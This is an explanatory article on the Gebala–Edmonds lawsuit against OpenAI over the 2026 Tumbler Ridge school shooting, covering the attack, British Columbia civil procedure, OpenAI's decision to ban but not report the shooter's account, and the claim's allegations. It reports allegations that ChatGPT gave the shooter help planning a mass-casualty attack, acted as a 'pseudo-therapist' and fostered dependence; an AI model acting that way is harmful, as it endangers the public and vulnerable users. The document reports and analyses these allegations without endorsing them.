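# The Gebala–Edmonds lawsuit against OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge school shooting

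## The shooting, the family and how a civil claim works in British Columbia

The Gebala–Edmonds lawsuit is a civil claim over the school shooting of 10 February 2026 in Tumbler Ridge, a mining town of about 2,400 people in northeastern British Columbia. Cia Edmonds and her daughters Maya and Dahlia Gebala filed it in the Supreme Court of British Columbia on 9 March 2026 against five entities of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account in June 2025. The family alleges that ChatGPT helped the shooter plan the attack and that OpenAI should have told the police. No court has ruled on whether OpenAI is liable.

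The B.C. claim was the first of several lawsuits over the events of one afternoon. In April the family filed a second suit, in a US federal court in San Francisco, and by the autumn other victims, the province and the local school district had also sued.

### 10 February 2026

Jesse Van Rootselaar, an 18-year-old who lived in the town, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at the family home. She then went to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, her former school, and killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. *Tumbler Ridge fatal shootings* (2026), which the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) published the next day, puts the first report of a shooter at about 1:20 p.m. Pacific time. Local RCMP officers reached the school within two minutes, while shooting was still going on. Minutes after going in, they found Van Rootselaar dead.

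On 12 February the RCMP (2026) released the names of the eight people she killed. Abel Mwansa, Kylie Smith, Zoey Benoit and Ticaria Lampert, all 12, died at the school, as did Ezekiel Schofield, 13, and Shannda Aviugana-Durand, 39, the educational assistant. Emmett Jacobs, 11, and his mother Jennifer Jacobs, 39, died at the house. (Some news reports call her Jennifer Strang.) The attack was Canada's deadliest school shooting since 1989.

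Early reports put the death toll at ten, including the shooter, because police believed one wounded victim had died on the way to hospital. She had survived, and police corrected the total to nine the next day.

The number of injured is harder to establish. Published figures range from two to "dozens", mostly because sources differ in what they count as an injury. In the RCMP's *Police Emergency Alert incident in Tumbler Ridge cancelled* (2026), issued on the day of the attack, police reported that two people had been flown to hospital with serious or life-threatening injuries and about 25 more were being assessed at the local medical centre for lesser injuries. Some outlets went on using the combined total of 27. But by the following day, the assessments had found "no discernible physical injuries" among the people who went to the clinic. Two days after that, in the RCMP's *Investigative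 update on Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), police referred to "the two surviving victims, Maya and Paige", the latter a 19-year-old woman. Yet as late as September, The Guardian (2026) wrote of "dozens more wounded".

The safest reading is that gunfire wounded two people who survived, and that about 25 others had medical checks that found no physical wounds. The larger group matters to the litigation because people can also sue over psychological harm. Bond (2026) reported in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that the thirty complaints of 2 September came from people present at the shooting, including students.

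### The three plaintiffs

Maya Gebala was a 12-year-old student at the school and a keen hockey player. Her aunt told Global News that Maya tried to lock the library door to protect the other children, then ran and hid under a table before the shooter hit her. Friends saw her finger move and carried her out of the building. Other accounts, including Global News' *Family of Tumbler Ridge shooting survivor sues OpenAI*, place her at the door when she was shot, but the difference does not affect the case against OpenAI.

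The shooter fired at Maya three times at close range, according to the claim as CTV News reported it. One bullet hit her head, another her neck, and the third grazed her cheek. The family describes the brain injury as catastrophic and expects it to impair her thinking and movement for the rest of her life.

Almost all public information about her recovery comes from her parents' Facebook posts, which reporters relayed, rather than from her doctors. An air ambulance took her to BC Children's Hospital in Vancouver, where she had emergency brain surgery. Her father, David Gebala, later recalled that doctors did not expect her to live through the first night. She opened an eye about ten days after the attack. Doctors removed her breathing tube in the first week of March, days before her mother filed the lawsuit, and moved her out of intensive care at the end of that month. CFJC Today's *Tumbler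 Ridge shooting victim Maya Gebala is out of intensive care* (2026) includes her father's description of her sitting up with therapists' help in a rehabilitation unit.

Progress after that was slow and uneven. On 9 April Edmonds announced that Maya would go to Los Angeles for specialised treatment (meadowlakeNOW, *Tumbler Ridge shooting victim Maya Gebala to head to L.A. for treatment*, 2026). An infection slowed her recovery for a time. Surgeons repaired her skull in a cranioplasty while she was still 12, and her father wrote afterwards that there were no visible signs of the infection, according to Narcity's *Surgery success for Tumbler Ridge shooting victim*. By mid-June she could leave BC Children's Hospital for a day out at a botanical garden in Vancouver (Hutchings, *Maya Gebala 'gets to experience life again' as family shares hopeful updates*, 2026).

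Maya Gebala went home on 29 October 2026, aged 13, after 262 days in hospital by her father's count. *Maya Gebala leaving hospital after 262 days* (Canadian Press, 2026) reports the milestones he listed that day. Counting back from them puts her first smile in early June and her first words at the end of August. In a video he posted, Maya punches the air when she hears she is going home. He wrote that "the road ahead is still long" in a post that *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivor released from hospital, family says* (Steacy, 2026) quotes at length.

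The family's lawyers described Maya's injuries less than a month after the shooting, nearly six months before she spoke again. A court would assess her losses on the medical evidence at trial, when doctors should know far more about what she can do and what care she will need. A better recovery than expected could lower the sum for future care, but it would not affect whether OpenAI is liable.

Dahlia Gebala, Maya's younger sister, was at the school during the lockdown and has been dealing with trauma since, according to family posts cited by the Western Standard. The girls' mother, Cia Edmonds, is the third plaintiff and sues both in her own right and on behalf of her daughters. David Gebala is not a plaintiff in the B.C. claim.

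### How a civil claim runs in British Columbia

The lawsuit is separate from the criminal investigation, which was still open in the summer. In its *Statement on Tumbler Ridge criminal investigation* (2026), from 7 July, the RCMP said it had reviewed more than 100 interview statements, was still analysing electronic devices and had not ruled out charges. US prosecutors charged an alleged accomplice in October. The RCMP also mentioned a coming coroner's inquest. An inquest jury in British Columbia determines how people died and can recommend changes, but it cannot legally make findings of legal responsibility. A court can decide in a civil claim whether OpenAI owes the family money.

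The Supreme Court of British Columbia is a trial court, despite its name. Its decisions can be appealed to the province's Court of Appeal and then, with permission, to the Supreme Court of Canada.

A case of this kind begins with a notice of civil claim. IBTimes UK reported that Edmonds filed one on 9 March. The notice sets out the facts the plaintiffs allege, the remedy they want and the legal basis for it. Nobody swears that its contents are true, and the court registry stamps it without checking whether they are. The court's rules forbid plaintiffs to state an amount for general damages, which include compensation for pain and suffering, so a notice does not show what such a case might be worth.

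The age of majority in British Columbia is 19, and anyone younger must sue through an adult, often a parent, called a litigation guardian. The guardian instructs the lawyer and makes the decisions, but the claim and any money it brings in belong to the child. A settlement binds the child only if the court approves it. The family did not have to file within a month, because most plaintiffs in the province have two years to sue, and for a child that period does not ordinarily start until the nineteenth birthday.

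A defendant does not have to do anything until the plaintiff serves the notice, which means formally delivering it. CanLII's *Notice of civil claim* (2024), from an unrelated dispute, shows that this step is ordinary, since the registry's stamp and the covering letter, marked for delivery by process server, have the same date. Service can take longer when the defendant is abroad, and OpenAI had not yet been formally served with the Edmonds claim when Global News first covered it.

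A defendant served in Canada has 21 days to respond, and one served in the United States has 35. In the response, the defendant admits each alleged fact, denies it or states that it has no knowledge of it, and gives its own version of the facts. A defendant that ignores the deadline risks losing by default.

A defendant has other options at this stage. It can dispute the court's jurisdiction before it answers on the merits. It can ask a judge to strike out the claim, and the judge then assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether the case would still be bound to fail. If the defendant thinks someone else shares the blame, it can bring that person or body into the case as a third party.

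If the claim survives, the two sides exchange documents. Each must list the documents in its possession or control that could help prove or disprove an important fact, including those that hurt its own case. OpenAI holds nearly all the important material in this lawsuit, including the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT and its own internal messages about them. Lawyers can then question the opposing party under oath in an examination for discovery, where a representative answers for a company. Neither side may use what it learns from the documents or the questioning outside the lawsuit without permission. The public may therefore see little of this material before a hearing or a trial, and most civil cases settle before trial.

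At trial, a judge, sometimes with a jury, decides whether the plaintiffs have proved their case on the balance of probabilities, meaning that each necessary fact is more likely true than not. This standard is much lower than the criminal standard of proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and it stays the same however serious the accusation.

The central legal theory in the B.C. claim is negligence, which has four elements:

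- Duty: OpenAI had a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm people in the plaintiffs' position (a duty of care).
- Breach: OpenAI did less than a reasonably careful company would have done in the same situation.
- Causation: the plaintiffs would not have suffered their injuries but for that failure, and the injuries were a reasonably foreseeable result of it.
- Loss: the plaintiffs suffered harm of a kind that the law compensates.

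The plaintiffs must prove all four elements, so OpenAI can win by defeating any one of them. Pointing out that somebody else fired the gun would not be enough, because an injury can have more than one legal cause. Maya's loss is hardly open to dispute, though its size may be. Dahlia and her mother may have more to prove about their own losses if they rely on psychological harm alone. Canadian courts require a serious and prolonged disturbance, beyond the ordinary distress that people are expected to bear, but not a diagnosed psychiatric illness.

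## June 2025 to March 2026: the banned account and how it became public

Whether OpenAI took reasonable care depends largely on what its staff knew in June 2025, eight months before the shooting, and what they did about it. The company has confirmed the outline of events, but most of the detail comes from unnamed people who spoke to a newspaper and from the plaintiffs' lawyers, and their accounts differ slightly.

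### The first account

Jesse Van Rootselaar, born on 4 August 2007, was 17 in June 2025. Over several days that month, she described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT, according to the Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). OpenAI has since gone to court to keep the chats sealed.

Software flagged the conversations first. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a statement from 28 April, gives the fullest public description of this monitoring. According to the statement, automated tools scan what users write and how they behave, partly by using classifiers, which sort text into categories such as threatening or harmless. Trained staff then read whatever the tools flag, because software can detect a worrying signal without identifying what the user meant. The details may have differed a year earlier.

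In a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister of artificial intelligence, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), described how the company handled the account. After the automated flag, human reviewers had to determine whether the account broke OpenAI's usage policies and whether it warranted a police referral. OpenAI banned the account for breaking the policies but decided not to contact the police.

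The ban cut Van Rootselaar off from that account and showed her that she had broken OpenAI's rules, but it gave nobody in Tumbler Ridge any warning. OpenAI also had no regular way to alert a parent. It introduced parental controls only that autumn, after she had turned 18. These let parents link their account to a teenager's and, in rare cases, be notified that the teenager may be in acute distress. O'Leary did not mention Van Rootselaar's age in her letter, and it is unclear whether the reviewers knew it.

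### Who wanted to call the police

The Wall Street Journal's account of the internal discussion relied on unnamed "people familiar with the matter". The family gave its version in the B.C. claim. Plaintiffs in the California suits have since made more specific allegations. Bond reported these in September, and *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reported them in November. OpenAI's side comes from press statements, the letter to Solomon and remarks by Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer.

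| Account | Who took part | What they concluded | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal, February 2026 | About a dozen employees | Some saw a sign of potential real-world violence and urged leaders to alert Canadian police | Unnamed leaders |
| B.C. claim, March 2026 | About 12 employees | The posts showed an imminent risk of serious harm, and police should be called | "Leadership" |
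| California plaintiffs, April to November 2026 | The Intelligence and Investigations team, including two employees who reviewed the account | The user posed a credible threat, and OpenAI should contact Canadian authorities | Executives outside that team |
| OpenAI | Human reviewers | No credible and imminent planning | No individual named |

Nobody disputes that software flagged the account, that people reviewed it, and that OpenAI banned it but did not contact the police until after the shooting. OpenAI has also acknowledged that it considered a police referral. The disagreement is over how many employees wanted one, how dangerous they thought the user was, and who overruled them.

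The B.C. claim alleges more than the Journal reported. The Journal reported that a dozen people debated and some wanted to call the police, whereas the family alleges that about twelve people recommended it and were "rebuffed". CTV News noted that parts of the claim closely match the article. The family's lawyers filed it 17 days after the article appeared, before they could have demanded documents from OpenAI in the lawsuit. They were probably working from the article, in which case the claim does little to corroborate it.

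The later figure of two is consistent with the earlier one if two reviewers recommended a referral and about ten colleagues joined the discussion. The later figure could also be more useful to a court, because if two people read the conversations as part of their job and advised calling the police, their reasons would matter more than how many people joined the discussion.

How alarmed the staff were matters even more because OpenAI's rule at the time required a risk that was both credible and imminent. If staff told their leaders that both conditions were met, the leaders did not follow the company's rule. If staff saw only a potential for violence, the leaders may have applied the rule correctly, and the plaintiffs would have to show that the rule itself was careless. The family alleges the first in the B.C. claim, while the Journal's account is closer to the second. The California allegations,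 as Bond and McIntyre reported them, fall somewhere in between because the reviewers thought the threat credible, but neither report describes them as calling it imminent.

It is also unclear who made the final decision. The September complaints blame executives responsible for public relations, including Chris Lehane. Kwon called that allegation "absolutely false". He told Bond that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that they define and apply the standards for referrals. In the remarks she quoted, he did not say who made the decision or deny that investigators had recommended going to the police.

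### The threshold in 2025

OpenAI's test was whether a case involved "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect* (2026), an Associated Press report. A case might fail this test because the violence was a fantasy and not credible, or because a serious plan was too far off.

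OpenAI has not said clearly which part of the test this account failed. The Associated Press paraphrased the company as having found no credible *or* imminent planning. A few days later, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI "did not identify credible and imminent planning". The first wording means the account failed both parts, while the second leaves open the possibility that reviewers thought the threat was credible but not imminent, which would fit what the California plaintiffs say they concluded. Internal messages from June 2025 could settle this.

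OpenAI's point is reasonable on timing alone, since the attack came eight months later and nothing on the public record shows that Van Rootselaar had chosen a date by June. But an imminence test tends to miss people who spend months working up to an attack. It also requires a company to judge how close someone is to violence from whatever they type.

OpenAI argues for a high bar because referrals can also do harm. The company told the Wall Street Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause a family. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, many of whom write about violence for fiction, for study or out of fear, so even a low rate of false alarms could send police to many innocent people's homes. Some outside experts shared the concern. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, which began as a Globe and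 Mail op-ed, law professor Michael Geist (2026) argued for making AI companies more open about their practices instead of having them report more users.

The argument is weaker in this case than in most because police already knew Van Rootselaar. They had gone to her home several times over mental-health concerns and had at one point removed guns from it, the Journal reported. OpenAI's reviewers presumably knew none of this, but an officer who received their report could have connected it with that history. Whether the police would then have prevented the shooting is a separate question of causation.

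### From the shooting to the newspaper report

OpenAI contacted the RCMP within days of the attack. The timing became a separate grievance because company employees had met a B.C. government representative on 11 February, the day after the shooting, to discuss opening an office in Canada, and had not mentioned the account. On 12 February OpenAI asked the province for a contact at the RCMP, and the province's director of policing connected the two.

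This sequence comes from a statement by the office of British Columbia Premier David Eby. The Globe and Mail reported it, and The Post Millennial relayed it in *OpenAI failed to disclose Canadian trans shooters ChatGPT history*. The Post Millennial is partisan, but the statement it quotes is specific: "OpenAI did not inform any member of government that they had potential evidence".

There may be an innocent explanation. Police named the shooter only on 11 February, so the employees at the meeting may not have known she had ever had an account. Evidence in a murder investigation should also go to the police, and OpenAI asked how to reach them a day later. The episode has little bearing on whether the company was negligent in June 2025, though it helps explain why the province was so angry.

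The Wall Street Journal made the account public on Friday 20 February. OpenAI confirmed that it had banned the account and decided not to refer it to police. The next day, RCMP spokesman Staff Sergeant Kris Clark confirmed that the company had reached out "after the incident", according to a news report that a Maryland state website reposted (MCAC, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, 2026).

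### The meeting in Ottawa and the letter to Solomon

By Monday the federal government was involved. The insauga article *OpenAI safety reps summoned to Ottawa after B.C. shooting incident, minister says* (2026) reported Solomon's announcement that he had called OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa. They met him and the ministers of justice, public safety and culture on the evening of Tuesday 24 February.

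Solomon said afterwards that the ministers were disappointed to have heard "no substantial new safety measures", according to Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). *AI minister 'disappointed' by OpenAI's response to enhancing safety after Tumbler Ridge* (Taylor, 2026) reported that he told reporters the next morning that "of course a failure" had occurred. Sean Fraser, the justice minister, told reporters that if changes were "not forthcoming very quickly, the government's going to be making changes", according to The Logic, a Canadian business news site. Ministers said they could do this through two planned bills, on privacy and online harms.

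O'Leary's letter arrived two days after the meeting. In it OpenAI promised to:

- keep revising its criteria for police referrals, with advice from the Canadian government and experts;
- set up direct contacts with Canadian police;
- point distressed users to help in their own area;
- get better at catching banned users who come back;
- review from time to time how sensitive its automated detection of violence should be.

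The letter also disclosed that a second account existed, and O'Leary wrote that under OpenAI's newer criteria, "we would refer the account banned in June 2025 to law enforcement". These two disclosures mattered more to the later lawsuits than any of the letter's promises.

### How the threshold changed

OpenAI's main test for notifying police has barely changed. In its April statement, OpenAI still promised to notify them when conversations show an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The earlier wording was "serious physical harm", but the change may be loose drafting, since the same statement reserves in-depth investigation for signs of "potentially serious, real-world harm".

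The revised criteria changed what evidence can satisfy the test. Reviewers can now find an imminent risk even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. The older criteria presumably gave more weight to those details. Mental-health and behavioural experts now also help with difficult cases.

Most of the revision seems to have come before the shooting, although it is often described as a response to it. O'Leary wrote on 26 February, sixteen days after the attack, that OpenAI had brought in experts to refine the criteria "several months ago". If so, the company loosened its rule between the ban and the shooting.

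OpenAI can use this chronology to argue that it was already improving its safeguards before anyone was hurt, but the plaintiffs can ask why, once it had decided that the old criteria were too rigid, it did not recheck the accounts it had assessed under them. O'Leary did not say whether it had. Such a review might have brought Van Rootselaar's account back to the reviewers' attention while there was still time to act.

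O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would refer the account today makes it harder to argue that the account contained too little to act on, because she was applying a different standard to the same account. It is not an admission that OpenAI broke its 2025 rule. The statement also reflects some hindsight, since everyone knew by then that the user was a killer. Reviewers who read the same conversations without knowing that might still disagree about them.

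In April, the day before the family sued in California, OpenAI published a statement describing a process with more stages. OpenAI said reviewers can dismiss a flagged conversation, act on a breach of the rules or pass the case up. A small number of cases then get a more thorough investigation, in which staff assess the overall risk against structured criteria, and the most serious go to the police. The statement did not name Tumbler Ridge.

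### The second account

OpenAI had a system for spotting people who open new accounts after a ban for violent activity, but it did not catch Van Rootselaar when she opened a second account and went on using ChatGPT. The company found out only after the police made her name public. It then passed the second account to the police as well, O'Leary told Solomon. BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* treated this as one of the letter's main revelations.

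O'Leary did not say when the second account was opened or whether anything in it had ever triggered the automated system. She promised to review that system's thresholds in the same paragraph of the letter, which might hint that nothing had, but she did not connect the two. She also did not explain why OpenAI could find the account from a name in the news but not from its records of the first account. Van Rootselaar may have signed up with different details each time, or the information may have been there all along and nobody had looked.

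The ban was the only precaution OpenAI is known to have taken. If a banned user could return simply by registering again, the ban did very little to protect the public, and the case for calling the police in June looks stronger. But OpenAI can argue that it could not act on conversations it had not connected to the shooter. That argument is weaker if OpenAI could easily have made the connection.

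### The calls with Altman

In early March the politicians took their complaints to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Solomon told him by Zoom on 4 March that the town deserved an apology (Canadian Press, *Solomon tells OpenAI CEO Sam Altman that Tumbler Ridge deserves apology*, 2026). *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reported that Solomon also wanted OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year and decide again whether the RCMP should see it. This would apply the new criteria to old cases, which O'Leary's letter had left unaddressed.

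Eby had his own call the following afternoon with Altman, O'Leary and Darryl Krakowka, the mayor of Tumbler Ridge. He asked for an apology and for OpenAI's support for a federal duty to report, according to Q107's *B.C. premier says OpenAI CEO is prepared to apologize to Tumbler Ridge*. Altman agreed to apologise, and did so in April in a letter to a local newspaper. OpenAI also agreed to help work out how mandatory reporting could operate.

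In CTV News' *OpenAI CEO agreed to apologize to Tumbler Ridge says BC premier*, Eby credits Altman with joining a call he had no obligation to take, and suggests that OpenAI's reporting standards were better than those of similar companies operating in Canada. He still thought they were inadequate and said that as long as reporting was optional, "that option to not report could be taken again". OpenAI had written the 2025 rule, applied it and later rewritten it, and no one outside the company had a say at any stage in whether the police should be told about a particular user.

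Eby wanted Parliament to change that for future cases. Four days after his call, and before the apology, Cia Edmonds and her daughters sued OpenAI over the shooting.

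## 9 March 2026: what the B.C. claim alleges

The Vancouver law firm Rice Parsons Leoni & Elliott filed the claim for the family 27 days after the shooting. Tumbler RidgeLines, the town's news site, published the longest extracts from it in *Cia, Maya and Dalia file lawsuit against OpenAI, makers of ChatGPT*.

The family accuses OpenAI of putting a dangerous product on the market, and of keeping quiet after its staff had recognised a dangerous user. Under Canadian law, a manufacturer owes a duty of care to anyone its product might foreseeably injure, but there is rarely a duty to report another person's plans to the police. This probably explains why the family made so many allegations about how ChatGPT works and did not rest its case on the decision not to call the police, which had dominated the news coverage.

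### The parties

Edmonds, Maya and Dahlia are the only plaintiffs, but several reports got this wrong. *Family sues OpenAI over mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, B.C* (2026), a two-sentence Canadian Press alert on the day of filing, attributed the claim to Maya's mother and father. The agency's fuller story that day, *Mother of wounded Maya Gebala sues OpenAI over mass shooting* (2026), had the right names. The Associated Press made the same mistake in the headline of *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026), and two weeks later the lawyer Stephen Thiele wrote in *Generative AI not immune from potential legal action* (2026) that the girls' parents had sued. Maya's father, David Gebala, claimed nothing in this action for his own distress or lost income.

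The Western Standard listed the five defendants, all companies in the OpenAI group. OpenAI's court filing (2025) in its dispute with Elon Musk gives the history behind most of their names. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* covers the October 2025 reorganisation, which created the two newest companies.

| Defendant | Place in the group |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | The nonprofit parent, which OpenAI's founders set up in December 2015 as OpenAI, Inc. |
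| OpenAI Group PBC | The main for-profit company since October 2025. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, must pursue a stated mission as well as profit |
| OpenAI OpCo LLC | The operating company. It began in 2018 as OpenAI L.P., the partnership through which OpenAI first took investors' money |
| OpenAI GP LLC | The company through which the nonprofit controlled the for-profit side before the reorganisation. "GP" stands for general partner, the member that runs a limited partnership |
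| OpenAI Holdings LLC | A holding company. Plaintiffs in earlier US lawsuits over ChatGPT have described it as the owner of the underlying technology |

The family had good reasons to name them all. An outsider cannot easily tell which company ran ChatGPT, which employed the people who reviewed the shooter's account, or which made the decision about the police. In the published extracts, the family's lawyers attribute everything to "the OpenAI Defendants" as a group. A parent company is not liable for a subsidiary's conduct merely because it owns the subsidiary, so a plaintiff who sues only the parent may be told, perhaps years later, that a subsidiary was responsible. The family also had a financial reason, because when several defendants share the fault, British Columbia law generally lets a blameless plaintiff collect the whole award from any one of them.

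A court can still release a company named in a claim. In November 2025, an Ontario court ruled that news publishers could sue six OpenAI companies there over the use of their articles, but it released four others because the publishers had not shown that those companies were involved, according to Wolanski and Taillieu in *Ontario Court Confirms Authority Over Challenges to AI Content Use*. The Ontario Superior Court of Justice's *Jackson v. OpenAI, Inc* (2026) lists all ten companies, and *Canadian News Media Companies v OpenAI (Jurisdiction Motion)*, from the publishers' lawyers at Lenczner Slaght, names the six that remained. Those six include the Foundation (under its old name), OpCo and Holdings. OpenAI GP was among the four released, and OpenAI Group PBC was not one of the ten.

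OpenAI GP was therefore probably the weakest choice of defendant in the B.C. claim, although the Ontario ruling concerned different conduct and OpenAI has appealed it. Three months later, the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) left out GP but named the other four companies, as well as OpenAI Global and Sam Altman. The family named no individual in March but added Altman when it sued in California.

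### Help with planning an attack

The most serious allegation is that ChatGPT gave the shooter practical help by telling her about methods of carrying out a mass killing and the types of weapons to use, and by describing earlier attacks. The family also alleges that OpenAI knew ChatGPT could provide "detailed, actionable information" on such subjects. It claims the company was careless even before the shooter opened an account, because it gathered harmful material indiscriminately, supplied it to ChatGPT and did nothing to stop users from retrieving it.

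The allegation is meant to cast OpenAI as a participant in the danger rather than a bystander. Courts distinguish misfeasance (causing or worsening a danger by one's own conduct) from nonfeasance (failing to protect someone from a danger one did not create), and they impose liability for misfeasance much more readily. In a passage that CTV News quoted, the family's lawyers call OpenAI's lack of safeguards and its "creation of the very situation that led to" the shooting "a misfeasance".

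Courts look at an activity as a whole, so a driver who fails to brake has driven badly, even though not braking is an omission. The family can similarly argue that OpenAI was actively running ChatGPT and did so without proper safeguards, even though a lack of safeguards may sound more like nonfeasance. The argument depends on ChatGPT having contributed to the attack.

The claim is more cautious than some of the coverage about what the chatbot helped to plan. The Canadian Press summarised it as saying that the chatbot helped the killer "plan and carry out the murders". In the extracts, the family alleges help with planning "a mass casualty event like the Tumbler Ridge Mass Shooting". The word "like" means the allegation could cover general conversations about mass shootings as well as a plan to attack this particular school. The extracts don't quote any of the conversations.

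The allegation that OpenAI had no safeguards is overstated if taken literally. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous requests, and the family itself says an automated system flagged the shooter's messages. The lawyers allowed for the possibility that some safeguards existed by writing that OpenAI took no steps "adequate or at all". A court would have focused on whether the steps were adequate.

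### Dependence and the "pseudo-therapist"

The family alleges that the shooter came to see ChatGPT as "a trusted confidante, collaborator, ally, and friend", and that OpenAI should have expected this. They also allege that the design created a risk that users "would become psychologically and socially dependent" on the chatbot, according to CBC News' *Family of Tumbler Ridge shooting victim suing OpenAI*. Mach's *Broader remedies, no caps on damages* (2026) reports that the family accuses OpenAI of putting user engagement ahead of safety and releasing ChatGPT without enough testing. The Peak, a Canadian newsletter, reported an allegation that the company knew of "hazardous defects".

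These allegations amount to a claim of negligent design. *Who is responsible when AI causes harm?*, by the law firm Torys, lists design negligence among the existing Canadian product claims that plaintiffs could bring over AI. A plaintiff generally has to show that a safer design was practical and that a careful designer would have chosen it. Proving that the product was dangerous is not enough in British Columbia. When the families sued in California, they added a claim under that state's form of strict product liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, as Lexpert's *Terms of service and negligence claims, third-party liability* explains.

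Dependence is harder to connect to the shooting than planning help is, because many people rely on a chatbot for company without hurting anyone. The family would need evidence that ChatGPT encouraged the shooter's violent ideas, or at least that her attachment to it kept her from people who might have intervened.

The lawyers single out GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model in June 2025. OpenAI replaced it as the default that August, so the family would also have to show which model the shooter used and when.

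The "pseudo-therapist" allegation is meant to establish that OpenAI had a duty to warn, meaning an obligation to alert a threatened person or the police to a danger posed by someone else. The family alleges that the shooter used ChatGPT for mental health support and counselling, that OpenAI knew or ought to have known that people routinely did so, and that OpenAI took on this duty by "knowingly and intentionally permitting" such use. The argument relies on a comparison with a human therapist whose patient reveals a plan to kill. It may or may not succeed under Canadian law, but without something like it the family has trouble explaining why OpenAI owed more than any other company whose customer says something alarming.

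In its more ordinary legal sense, which Torys uses, "failure to warn" means that a manufacturer did not tell buyers about a product's risks. Warning the shooter that ChatGPT was no substitute for a therapist would have done little to protect Maya. Her family needs a broader duty, closer to the one B.C. lawyer Kyla Lee describes, under which someone who creates or controls a source of danger can owe a warning to people foreseeably at risk. Lee calls the theory real but difficult, and says that using it against an AI company is novel.

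The family alleged that OpenAI had a duty to report "clear and imminent risks of serious bodily harm or death" when the chats identified the people at risk "with reasonable specificity". The wording resembles the test the Supreme Court of Canada set in *Smith v. Jones* (1999) for when public safety can override a professional's duty of confidentiality. A duty this narrow is easier for a court to accept, since it would not require AI companies to report every violent remark, but it is also harder to prove that OpenAI breached it. None of the published extracts identifies a person whom the shooter threatened.

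The allegation of imminence is also a problem. The family alleges, in the same passage, that OpenAI knew or ought to have known about "long-range planning" and that the shooter posed an imminent risk. A long-range plan can become an imminent risk as time passes, but OpenAI's staff reviewed her messages about eight months before the attack, when "long-range" fits better.

### Age checks and parental consent

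OpenAI's documentation required users under 18 to have a parent's consent. The family alleges that the company "took no steps to implement age verification or parental consent procedures". They are accusing OpenAI of carelessly failing to enforce a safety rule that the company itself had thought necessary. A judge can treat a company's rule as evidence of what reasonable care required, even though the rule is not law.

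This allegation is stronger for the first account than for the second. The shooter turned 18 on 4 August 2025, and OpenAI has not said when she opened the second account, though Tumbler RidgeLines implies that she was under 18 when she used both. Once she was 18, even a perfect age check would have given her access. The family would have to prove that her use of ChatGPT as a minor did lasting harm, or that a parent would have stepped in if OpenAI had asked for consent.

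The family uses OpenAI's charter, a public statement of the company's principles, in a similar way. Their lawyers quote its commitment "to avoid enabling uses of AI or AGI that harm humanity" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can). A court seems unlikely to enforce a promise this general, but the promise helps to show that OpenAI had harmful uses in mind and so could foresee them.

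### The overruled staff and the second account

The claim alleges that OpenAI's leaders "rebuffed" about twelve employees who wanted the police to be told. This allegation is meant to prove breach, the second element of negligence. If it is accurate, the leaders had a specific warning and an easy way to act on it. A court would find carelessness more easily in that case than if OpenAI had missed one user among hundreds of millions.

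The family sometimes overstates OpenAI's inaction. CBC News quoted an allegation that the company knew of the shooter's planning but "took no steps to act upon this knowledge". Elsewhere the family acknowledges that OpenAI banned the shooter's first account, calling this "the only step" it took.

Mach wrote that the shooter described gun violence to ChatGPT in the weeks before the attack. The messages that staff reviewed were much older, dating from the late spring or early summer of 2025, according to Tumbler RidgeLines' account of the filing.

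The family alleges that OpenAI "failed to detect and ban" the shooter's second account, and that the shooter used it to keep planning scenarios of gun violence and to receive more counselling. The alleged wrong is that OpenAI failed to make its ban work. This helps the family argue causation, because OpenAI would find it harder to dismiss conversations from shortly before the February attack as too old to matter. But OpenAI says it discovered the second account only after the shooting, so the family would have to prove that a careful company would have found it sooner.

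### What the plaintiffs could have known

The family's lawyers had not seen OpenAI's internal records when they wrote the claim. Some of their allegations repeat what journalists or OpenAI had already published, while others concern conversations that OpenAI had not released.

| Allegation | What was public by 9 March | What OpenAI's records could add |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders overruled staff who wanted to call the police | The Wall Street Journal's report of 20 February | Who recommended what, and the reasons leaders gave |
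| The second account went undetected | O'Leary's letter of 26 February | When the shooter opened it and what she wrote |
| No age check or parental consent | OpenAI's own rules for users | Whether anyone at OpenAI knew or guessed her age |
| A design that fosters dependence, released too early | Similar allegations in earlier lawsuits over chatbots | Safety tests and internal warnings about GPT-4o |
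| ChatGPT acted as a "pseudo-therapist" | That many people used ChatGPT for emotional support | Whether the shooter did, and how ChatGPT answered |
| ChatGPT helped with planning | That she had described gun violence to it | Whether its replies gave her anything useful |

The lawyers probably drew on more than the Journal's article. IBTimes UK reported that the claim also draws heavily on O'Leary's letter to the federal government, which is plausible at least for the second account, since OpenAI disclosed it in that letter. The design allegations probably have a different origin. According to Thiele, plaintiffs in recent lawsuits against chatbot companies commonly allege that developers make the products addictive and draw users into emotional dependence for profit. The Tumbler Ridge family made much the same accusation.

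The most serious allegations had the least public evidence behind them, because OpenAI had published none of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. The family may have had private sources, since Tumbler Ridge is a small town where many people knew her. But unless someone had shown the lawyers a copy of the conversations, any account of ChatGPT's replies was second-hand at best.

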